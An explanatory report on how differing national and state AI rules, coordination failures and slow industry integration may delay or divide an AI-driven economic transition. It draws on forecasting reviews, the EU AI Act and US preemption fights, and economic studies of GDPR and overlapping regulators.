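# Can differing rules, coordination failures and slow industry adoption hold back a rapid AI transition?

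## What might be slowed, and by what?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. When forecasters quantify this, they often use a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasts. The term describes AI's effects, so a system able to transform an economy may exist for years before the economy changes.

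Some people expect AI to remake most industries within a few years. Others expect it to take decades, because they think the pace depends largely on things outside the AI systems, such as the law, the incentives of the people who would have to change what they do, and the time an industry needs to reorganise. In this report, a brake is anything outside an AI system's own abilities that delays its development, use or effects.

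Differing rules, coordination failures and slow industry adoption might hold back an AI transition even if AI is highly capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human needs for the same work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities are getting harder to measure.

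Models do less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

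### Three brakes

Regulatory fragmentation means that the same product or activity faces different rules from different governments or agencies. A hairdresser licensed in one American state may need another licence, and sometimes more training, to do the same work in the next. A company that sells software for screening job applicants can likewise face different requirements in each state or country it enters. Where the differing rules come from US states, Congress can sometimes remove the differences through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

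In a coordination failure, people remain in a situation that is worse for all of them than one they could reach by acting together, because nobody gains by moving alone. Ten friends may all prefer a new messaging app but keep using the old one for years, because whoever switches first has nobody to message.

Slow industry integration is the remaining factor that could slow the transition. Integration means reorganising work, data, equipment, training and responsibility so that an industry can gain from a technology. A restaurant that buys an oven that cooks twice as fast will not serve twice as many dinners if one waiter still carries every plate. Carrying plates is then a weak link, an essential step that limits total output however fast the other steps improve. The owner may have to hire staff, rearrange the kitchen and rewrite the menu before the oven pays for itself.

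Adoption is the choice of a person, team or firm to use a technology, such as the owner's decision to buy the oven. Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads and deepens across an economy. A country can have a lot of adoption but, for some time, not much diffusion.

### Four stages between the laboratory and the economy

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) give a widely discussed account of where the delays fall. Technologies that are "normal" in their sense can be major ones, such as electricity and the internet. Both are general-purpose technologies, which are used in most industries, keep improving and prompt further inventions. They reject the picture of AI as something close to a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

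The older theory of how innovations spread separates developing a technology from diffusing it. Narayanan and Kapoor divide each of these into two stages, making four in total.

Research produces *new methods* that make models more capable. *Products* turn those capabilities into something people can rely on, which is hard. Narayanan points out in a slide presentation of *AI as Normal Technology* that a model may pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. People also expect software to behave consistently, and language models often do not. In *early adoption*, users learn what the product is good for, where it fails and how to work around the failures. *Structural adaptation* involves changes that no single user can make, such as new business models, new divisions of labour and sometimes new laws. In a conversation with the technology publisher Tim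 O'Reilly, Narayanan called this the most time-consuming step.

Narayanan's example of structural adaptation is business software. Today a software company builds one program, and thousands of clients adapt their work to it. If AI could write complex programs on request, developers might instead work with each client to generate software for that team. Narayanan told O'Reilly that he expects this change to take decades, and that the delay has little to do with how fast AI improves.

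| Stage | Narayanan's example | Where progress shows | Brakes that bite hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | None of the three directly |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | Regulatory fragmentation |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | The start of industry integration: learning and safety checks |
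| Structural adaptation | Software made for each client | Economic indicators | Coordination failure and industry integration, with fragmentation where laws must change |

Regulatory fragmentation first matters when a developer has a product to sell and must decide where to release it and in how many versions. It matters again during structural adaptation, when an industry needs many legislatures, rather than one, to change their laws. Coordination failure has little effect on early adoption, because a programmer who likes a code editor can use it whatever colleagues do. It becomes serious once the gain depends on hospitals, insurers and regulators all changing together. Industry integration begins with the first users and takes up most of structural adaptation.

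Developers can speed up some of this adoption. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the machinery maker John Deere, where they work directly with farmers on recommendations for applying pesticide. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) as a sign that AI companies have begun to work on early adoption themselves. They are less optimistic about structural adaptation. They argue that users change their habits slowly but predictably, whereas nobody can predict when a coordination problem will be solved or an old institution reformed. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from failing to modernise it is now clear.

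The four-stage model also explains a disagreement over terms. AI companies can now give hundreds of millions of people access to a new ability almost at once. Many observers call this rapid diffusion, but Narayanan and Kapoor call it deployment. In their view, diffusion depends on how many people use the ability, for how long and for what. In 2025, almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day.

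The top row of the table needs one qualification. Narayanan argues that AI has largely finished learning from the internet and must now learn from use, as self-driving cars did over decades. If he is right, slow adoption can indirectly hold back new methods, even where no rule or incentive affects the laboratory.

### When the ability exists and when its effects arrive

Sarma and colleagues mark three points in time along the same path. *Capability existence* is when an AI system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that made it. *Operational deployment* is when people use that ability in common products or workflows. The *onset of societal transformation* is when the ability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. Capability existence falls in Narayanan and Kapoor's stage of new methods, and the onset of transformation falls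 somewhere in structural adaptation.

Many apparent disagreements about AI disappear once we separate when AI will gain a capability from when that capability will affect the economy. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues shows a similar gap. The median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues read the later date as including economic deployment as well as capability. Some of the 69-year gap may reflect the wording of the questions rather than an expected delay, because rewording a question without changing the definition can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years.

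Some of the disagreement is real. Sarma and colleagues call the speed of diffusion a "crux", a specific question on which different answers produce different forecasts. They separate it from whether present methods can reach human-level AI and from "takeoff", meaning how fast AI improves after that. Separating these questions allows for combinations that a single timeline hides. Abilities could improve rapidly inside laboratories while the economy barely changes, in which case outsiders would see little of what was happening. Or modest improvements could spread quickly enough to transform the economy without any large jump in ability.

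Those who expect rapid diffusion often cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but their main argument is about systems that do not exist yet. A sufficiently capable AI might adapt itself to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up its own deployment, while commercial and military competition pushes everyone to use it. On this view, the slow adoption of electricity is a poor guide to AI, because electricity could not help organisations adopt it.

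Those who expect slow diffusion answer that regulators must still approve products, courts must still assign liability and managers must still reorganise their firms. Changes to the physical world need robots, factories and power lines. Workers and voters may resist. They also think sign-ups are the wrong measure. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the popular chart of ChatGPT's growth compares it with social networks, which are of little use until one's friends have joined, and with Spotify, which was invitation-only at first. A year after reaching 100 million users, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million. They add that two months is too short for the hard parts of diffusion even to begin.

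The evidence Sarma and colleagues assemble is inconclusive. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's range, but worse work on tasks outside it. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Danish data through early 2024 showed almost no effect on the labour market. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in these studies, so the results are weak evidence of what AI can do for a worker today. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is probably the more lasting finding, because so many claims about AI's usefulness rely on what users report.

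Even the lack of a visible effect of AI on national statistics is consistent with both sides of the debate. Economists describe a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity falls while firms invest in reorganising around a technology, then rises. An economy at the bottom of the curve looks much like one in which the technology does not matter. Sarma and colleagues doubt that more of the current kind of data will settle the question, and suggest that we may need to see what happens when far more capable systems meet the same obstacles.

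### Later, unevenly or never

People who say that something will "hold back" AI can mean three different things.

Obstacles can slow, segment or cap an AI transition. Let f(t) be the share of AI's possible benefit that an economy would realise, without obstacles, within t years of AI becoming able to provide it. *Slowing* delays the same outcome by d years, so the share at time t becomes f(t − d). *Segmenting* gives each country or industry its own delay, so one may be nearly finished while another has hardly begun. *Capping* keeps the share below some ceiling c, smaller than 1, however long one waits.

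Segmenting is the easiest of these to see. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. This large difference in speed does not by itself show that differing rules are the cause, because income, electricity and internet access also vary between those places.

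Delayed adoption and capped adoption are much harder to tell apart while they are happening than in hindsight. Suppose a tenth of hospitals use a diagnostic tool five years after its launch. Adoption could be on course to reach every hospital in thirty years, or to level off at a third of them. Evidence of delay is therefore weak evidence for a ceiling. The case for a ceiling needs a separate reason why adoption would stop, such as a law that reserves criminal sentencing for human judges and is never repealed.

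### What would make a brake durable

A limit is durable if it still holds when AI becomes much more capable, when the gains from using it grow, and when rivals start using it. A limit that fails any of these tests may still delay the transition by ten or twenty years, which is a long time for anyone planning a career or a budget.

*Greater capability* removes some obstacles but not others. Staff who need months to learn a clumsy tool may need only an afternoon with one that can explain how to use it, but a statute that requires a doctor's signature on a prescription still applies when the software improves. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on external obstacles like this, which they think AI cannot overcome by improving its own design. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better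 AI systems. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still names it as the kind of break that could end the framework's usefulness.

*Larger gains from use* make people willing to accept more disruption. A firm that ignores a tool that would save 2% of its costs may rewrite its procedures for one that would save 40%. Larger gains do less to overcome coordination failures, because these depend on how much the first person to move gains. If ten friends share a messaging app, the first to switch to a far better one still has none of the others to message there.

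*Rivals who adopt* put pressure on whoever holds out. If the restaurant across the street reorganises its kitchen, the owner with one waiter loses customers and has to respond. That pressure depends on customers having somewhere else to go, and a national air traffic service has no competitor. Its government may have rivals, though. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Sarma and colleagues cite, argues that past technological revolutions favoured the great powers that spread a technology broadly through their economies, whether or not they had pioneered it. A government that accepts his argument has a motive to ease constraints on adoption that no domestic competitor could.

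Whether a brake passes these tests depends partly on choice. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are external to the systems "and should be", and they call their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction. Voters can keep the rule about the doctor's signature after software has made it unnecessary, or repeal it before then.

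## How do differing national rules slow AI or divide its market?

Regulatory fragmentation adds the cost of adapting a product to different countries' rules to whatever each rule costs by itself. If every country required a doctor to sign each prescription that an AI system drafts, a company selling the software would build one signature step and use it everywhere. If one country instead required a doctor's signature, another a pharmacist's and a third an annual government audit, the company would need three versions of its product, even if each rule were mild.

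### What each extra rulebook costs

Much of the cost of complying with regulations is fixed. Lawyers have to read them, engineers have to change the product and someone has to write the documentation, whether the company serves a thousand customers or ten million. A company that cares only about profit enters a market if it expects to earn more there than compliance costs.

Suppose five markets would earn a large firm 20, 10, 5, 3 and 1 million a year, and a small firm a tenth of that. Each market has its own rules, and complying with them costs either firm 0.8 million a year. The large firm enters all five, because even the smallest earns it more than that, and keeps 39 − 4 = 35 million. The small firm would earn 2, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 million, so it enters only the first two and keeps 3 − 1.6 = 1.4 million.

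If the five governments instead agree on one common rulebook, each firm pays to comply only once. The small firm then enters all five markets and keeps 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.1 million, more than twice as much as before. The large firm's profit rises by only 9%, to 38.2 million.

When each market has its own rules, people in the three smaller markets can still buy the large firm's product, but they lose the competitor that might have lowered its price and anything that only small firms make. Fritz and Giardini, who run the Digital Policy Alert, a public record of technology regulation, also argued in about 2024 that differing rules hurt small firms most and leave global reach to large ones.

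A common rulebook can be demanding and still help the small firm, which would gain from it at any cost below 2.5 million, about three times the cost of a separate rulebook. Governments could also help without writing identical rules. If work done for the first rulebook cut the cost of each later one to 0.25 million, the small firm would enter four markets. Fritz and Giardini call this kind of reuse interoperability. Their example is a document in which Singapore and the United States match the items in Singapore's AI testing framework to those in the American guide to managing AI risk.

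### Late launches, withdrawals and waiting

Companies rarely prepare for every country's rules at once. They start where they expect to earn the most for the least work, so customers elsewhere get the product later. This delay matters more for AI than for most goods because models improve so fast. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, a country that receives each model seven months late will have models that handle tasks about a quarter as long as the newest ones can.

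Fritz and Giardini cite Meta's delayed launch of its AI tools in the European Union and Apple's decision to keep its AI out of Europe. Both companies brought AI products to the EU in spring 2025, so both absences were temporary. Rules can divide the AI market even if they don't mention AI. Apple, for example, had blamed competition law. Sun (2026), in *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation*, finds that privacy, data protection and cybersecurity dominate enforcement against AI worldwide.

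Some companies leave a market altogether. In the worked example, that happens when a market is small, but a large market can also lose suppliers if its rules are burdensome enough. Google pulled its search engine out of China rather than comply with censorship, and OpenAI left in 2024, though hostility between the US and Chinese governments probably also mattered. Such exits can divide the market when a country has domestic companies to replace the foreign ones, as China did. A small country may have no replacements, so losing foreign suppliers can slow adoption there.

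Unsettled rules give companies a reason to wait. Suppose entering a market costs 2 million and will bring in 3 million over the product's life, but there is an even chance that the final rules will force the company to spend the 2 million again. Entering now yields an average profit of 3 − 2 − (0.5 × 2) = 0. Waiting a year for the final text might cost 0.5 million in lost sales, which leaves a profit of 3 − 0.5 − 2 = 0.5 million. So the company waits, even though it would enter now under either version of the rules if it knew which one was coming.

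Companies can also ignore a rule that nobody enforces. A count of statutes therefore overstates how much they slow anyone down.

### When one strict rule spreads

A company may find it cheaper to build one product that meets the strictest rules and sell it everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", after the city where the EU makes many of its rules. When the EU required USB-C charging ports, Apple switched its phones to USB-C worldwide.

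Suppose that, of the same five markets, the one worth 10 million to the large firm has the strictest rulebook, and a product built to it satisfies the other four. Selling that version everywhere saves the large firm the cost of complying with four rulebooks, or 3.2 million. But the strict version may be more cautious or lack a feature, and so earn less in the other four markets. Those markets bring in 29 million, so the firm will accept a loss of up to 11% there before separate versions become more profitable. The small firm, which could otherwise afford to enter only two markets, would accept a loss of more than half.

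Companies can vary software by country more easily than hardware. Apple would have needed two production lines to sell phones with different charging ports in different markets, but an AI company can switch off a feature for users in one country. I expect the Brussels effect to be weaker for rules about what a chatbot may do than for rules about how a company trains the underlying model, because the company trains that model once and copies it everywhere.

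The EU's AI Act also binds companies based elsewhere when they sell into the EU (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A Brussels effect would occur only if those companies also followed the Act's rules outside the EU, and an American company could instead obey the Act for its European customers and change nothing for anyone else.

### Four possible outcomes

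In the law article *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) argue that companies can exploit the countries with the weakest rules if governments let AI products cross borders freely, but that the market breaks up if each government insists on its own rules. They set out four ways this could end in a summary for the website ProMarket.

With *multiple local regimes*, countries keep different rules but tolerate some evasion, and companies keep operating across borders. This works when compliance is cheap. If complying with each rulebook in the example cost 0.05 million, the small firm would enter every market even without an agreement between governments.

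*International harmonisation* means governments narrow the differences between their rules through treaties, shared rulemaking or mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's approval. Competition authorities did something similar for mergers, because a single country could block a large international deal. Harmonisation tends to be slow, and it is harder where national security is involved.

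Under *unilateral imposition*, or the Brussels effect, one powerful jurisdiction sets the standard for the rest. *Global fragmentation* is the most divided outcome, in which governments insist on full control whatever the consequences, and companies must build separate products or abandon some countries.

In mid-2025 Lancieri and colleagues thought neither global harmonisation nor a Brussels effect was likely in the short to medium term. They expected "strategic fragmentation", in which countries guard their independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data but cooperate where the benefits are clear. They also warned that rules could converge without negotiation if companies persuaded every government to regulate very little. Their model sorts possible outcomes but doesn't assign them probabilities. The laws in force in December 2026 have elements of each outcome.

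### The European Union after the Digital Omnibus

The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices and requires that users be told when they are talking to a chatbot. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those that power ChatGPT.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems that were due to start in August 2026 and adds a ban. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that check compliance. The law attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to these delays.

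| What applies | From |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Chatbots must identify themselves; deepfakes need labels | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent; machine-readable marks on the output of older generators | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
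| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| High-risk systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 |

The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a general pause. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

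The delay gives companies fixed dates to plan around, but it could also discourage them from improving some products. Outside the public sector, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly. For example, a company that launched a hiring tool in November 2027 could avoid the duties by leaving its design largely unchanged.

A single statute can also have several enforcers. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, which gives large developers one supervisor for the whole EU. A start-up that builds on somebody else's model generally answers to national authorities and may have to deal with several, even though it has more to gain from a single supervisor. One national regulator told Tech Policy Press (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But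 Enforcement Remains Unclear*) that the EU had not yet fully defined how the AI Office and national authorities would divide the work of enforcing the new ban. Breaking any of the Act's bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### American states and the attempts to override them

In the United States, the states have written most of the AI law. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Many of these laws deal with a few narrow harms. Nearly every state prohibits sexual deepfakes, and more than half restrict deceptive AI-made campaign material. A company selling, say, accounting software therefore faces less varied rules than one might expect from the total.

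California and New York also regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents.

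Laws about decisions that affect people differ more. Illinois bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. The Texas law, also in force since January 2026, bars building or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate, and an unequal effect is not enough to prove intent. The same screening tool could therefore break the Illinois law but comply with the Texas one.

Colorado's 2024 act went furthest. It required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, with risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The state delayed the start to June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. Any company that prepared early for the 2024 act had spent money on duties that never took effect.

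The federal government has tried several times to override state laws like these. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the past year's attempts and the objections of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group.

| Date | Attempt at preemption | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI regulation, inside a large budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99 votes to 1 |
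| Late 2025 | A plan by House leaders to add preemption to the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which sets up a task force to sue states and withholds some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws | In effect, but no court ruling against a state AI law yet |
| March 2026 | A White House framework that asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
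| June 2026 | A draft House bill with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Its sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement that federal law overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would replace some state rules for developers of advanced models | In committee, with a rewrite under way |

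The draft behind the June entry was 269 pages long, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, then wrote the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, with stricter rules for larger developers.

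The FRONTIER Act aims to prevent a patchwork of state AI rules, but it would override only some of them. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from advanced AI. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, including employers. The few companies that build the most powerful models would follow one set of rules for those risks, while a firm selling hiring software would still have to follow separate rules in Illinois and Texas.

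In November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. A floor gives companies a common minimum, but each state can still add stricter rules of its own. It also creates a new dispute over who decides whether a state law is more protective.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

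The argument over preemption mixes two complaints, that state rules differ and that they are too strict. The Cato Institute, which favours free markets, makes both in a 2025 paper. It argues that varied state laws leave developers uncertain, and that a large state can set terms for smaller ones through a "Sacramento effect", the Californian version of the Brussels effect. It also argues that regulation discourages some products from ever appearing. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, counters that companies benefit from their own claim that regulation blocks innovation. It points to the industry's fight against a 2024 California bill to require basic documentation and review from only the largest developers.

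Asking what a company would accept in place of the patchwork can help show whether it objects to the differences between rules or to their strictness. In the worked example, a small firm that objects only to the differences would accept a common rulebook that costs three times as much as a separate one. A company that supports preemption only when the national rule is light objects mostly to strictness.

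### China, South Korea and Japan

China regulates AI through separate rules for recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media (2023) and public generative AI services (2023), and has no single AI statute. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has needed both visible labels and hidden ones in the file. The generative AI rules exempt organisations that do not offer the service to the public, so a factory can use a model internally without the assessment or registration.

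China has been discussing a general AI law for years. The government put one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, and in November 2026 the Chinese news site ifeng reported that the economic planning agency intended to speed up AI legislation. AI policy also varies within the country. In *Techno-Federalism*, Wu (2025) finds that local governments have been pivotal in carrying out AI policy and experimenting with it. In the United States, the states lead and the federal government has a limited role, but Wu sees both countries moving towards a fragmented approach.

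South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Like the EU, South Korea requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI and sets extra duties for "high-impact" uses. Larger foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country, a small example of the fixed costs each new market adds. But fines are capped at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing any.

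Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful uses and give advice, but it contains no fines. Privacy and copyright law still apply, but complying with the AI-specific rules costs a small foreign firm almost nothing.

### Where the rules conflict and where they only differ

Few AI laws conflict in the sense that obeying one means breaking another. A company can put China's visible label and the EU's machine-readable mark on the same image. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline, although it may have to send different information to a different office. Fritz and Giardini worry that duplicate reports take up time engineers need to fix the problem.

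The FTC's proposed statement rests on the administration's theory that a state law against discriminatory results could push a developer to alter accurate answers and so deceive consumers, in breach of federal law. EPIC replies that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

Two countries' rules can force a company to build separate products even when one product could legally comply with both. For example, no other country requires a chatbot to say what China's content rules forbid, so a company could legally sell its censored Chinese version everywhere, but customers elsewhere would not want it.

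Agreement on principles has not stopped national rules from differing. Fritz and Giardini compared 11 national rulebooks, coding 70 requirements that carry out the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. China devoted over 30% of its requirements to fairness, against 15% in the EU, where over 40% concerned accountability. To make AI fair, both required data protection and non-discrimination, but China added content moderation and the EU added human oversight. These shares roughly indicate priorities but are a poor measure of cost, since one audit can cost more than ten notices. The EU and American laws have also changed since the comparison was made.

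Rules are converging most clearly on synthetic media. The EU, China, South Korea and California all have rules on disclosing AI-generated content, and California's legislature moved the start of its AI Transparency Act to 2 August 2026, the date the EU's transparency rules began. Rules for the most powerful models are also becoming more alike. California, New York and the EU all ask developers to document risks and report serious incidents.

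Rules on high-risk decisions have also grown closer, but this is because the EU postponed its requirements and Colorado dropped many of its own before either set had taken effect, partly under pressure to compete. These changes reduce the burden on companies for now, but they have not produced a common set of rules.

Even similar duties can carry very different penalties. Sun finds that countries have converged on rules for synthetic media but not on enforcing them. A company that fails to tell users they are dealing with AI risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the EU, but at most 30 million won in South Korea.

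## What have differing rules cost so far?

To measure what a rule costs, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. Most compare a group that the rule affects with a similar group that it doesn't, before and after the rule begins. If software investment grows 2% in a country with a new law and 10% in a neighbour without one, they estimate that the law reduced growth in investment by 8 percentage points. That estimate is right only if investment would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both countries.

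Most AI laws are too new to study with this method. Better evidence comes from the overlapping agencies of the US federal government, the EU's privacy law, and Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT in 2023.

### Several agencies for one subject

In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022) separate the cost of having several regulators from the cost of having a lot of regulation. They sorted the text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules and notices, into 100 topics and worked out which agencies wrote about each one. If wₐ is agency a's share of the text on a topic, the topic's fragmentation is 1 − Σwₐ². A topic covered by only one agency scores 0, and one split equally between two agencies scores 0.5. Nuclear materials scored below 0.4 and freedom of information about 0.95.

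Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured a firm's exposure to fragmentation by how much of its annual report concerned fragmented topics. They compared listed American firms from 1995 to 2019 with others in the same industry and with their own earlier years, holding constant the amount of regulatory text. When a firm's exposure rose by one standard deviation, its overhead costs rose the next year by about one cent per dollar of assets. Productivity and return on assets fell slightly, by 3% and about 5% of a standard deviation respectively.

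The effect on competition looks larger. The same rise in exposure was associated with a firm having about six fewer close competitors; the median firm had 26. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) add that small firms became more likely to leave their industry.

Two agencies may duplicate each other's work by asking for the same pollution figures on two forms, or they may be inconsistent and ask for the figures in different units. Kalmenovitz and colleagues think inconsistency does more harm than duplication, because fragmentation did less harm where agencies mostly wrote their documents together. But the estimated effect on overhead costs was only about a fifth smaller in those cases, so coordination between agencies seems to leave much of the burden in place.

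The study's main weakness is that no sudden event gave some firms more regulators and left others alone, so firms in difficulty might have both attracted more agencies and earned less. The results held when the researchers dropped firms that had changed industry or whose assets had grown or shrunk by more than 20%. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Federal agencies also answer to one president and one Congress, so their rules probably conflict less than those of separate countries. But an American firm cannot avoid federal regulators the way it can stay out of a small foreign market.

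### What the EU's privacy law did

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and began to apply in May 2018, governs how organisations collect, store and use personal data. It replaced a directive that each member state had written into national law in its own way, so it made rules more alike within the EU, but it also widened the gap between the EU and the United States. Studies of its effects mostly measure the cost of a strict rule, minus what firms saved by having one set of rules across the EU.

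The most dramatic estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47%. The paper estimates that this fall in new apps would eventually reduce the value consumers get from the app market by about a third.

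They acknowledge that they had no proper comparison group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 38% and 50% of apps by developers in six countries culturally distant from Europe, including India and Japan. The GDPR could have caused those losses too, since it covers anyone who handles EU residents' data, or something else could have caused apps to disappear everywhere.

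Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google was removing the apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it began its first large clear-out of old and low-quality apps. More than 116,000 disappeared on one day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and there was no comparable drop in its store. Janßen and colleagues point out that apps that requested sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to disappear. But Google was also removing apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy, so either the GDPR or Google's clear-out could explain that pattern.

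The fall in new apps is stronger evidence, because the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store. But when Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, only one in eleven had decided against launching an app they had already built. The survey missed developers who had given up altogether.

Jia, Jin and Wagman provide a better comparison for investment, using venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, monthly deals in EU technology firms fell by 26% relative to those in American firms. The drop was largest in the first six months, and some of it lasted into 2019. Deals by foreign investors fell by 22%, against 12% for investors from the same country as the firm.

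This method can overstate the loss if investors moved their money from one group to the other. Suppose the EU and the United States each have 100 deals, and ten move from the EU to the United States. The EU now has 90 and the United States 110, so EU deals have fallen by 18% relative to American ones, although the EU has lost only 10% of its deals. A comparison with other countries gave a similarly large drop, but money could have moved to those countries too.

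The timing does suggest that the GDPR caused the decline in investment. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, a journal article by the same economists, found much smaller effects between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018 than afterwards. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors offset part of the decline by investing alongside European partners.

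The cost looks much smaller for established firms. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud computing company to compare firms that operate only in the EU with similar American firms from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computation, relative to the American firms. Demirer and colleagues calculate that the law raised the cost of using data by 22% on average, and by less for large firms.

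Total production costs rose by only 0.1% in manufacturing and 0.6% in software, because data is a small share of most firms' costs. Across the industries studied, the increase still comes to €18 billion a year. This estimate leaves out multinationals, lost innovation and the value people place on the privacy of their data.

A rise of less than 1% in costs is compatible with a quarter fewer venture deals if the GDPR cost established firms little and deterred many new ones, as one would expect when much of the cost of compliance is fixed. The cost estimate comes from a cloud company's records, which don't include firms that never started.

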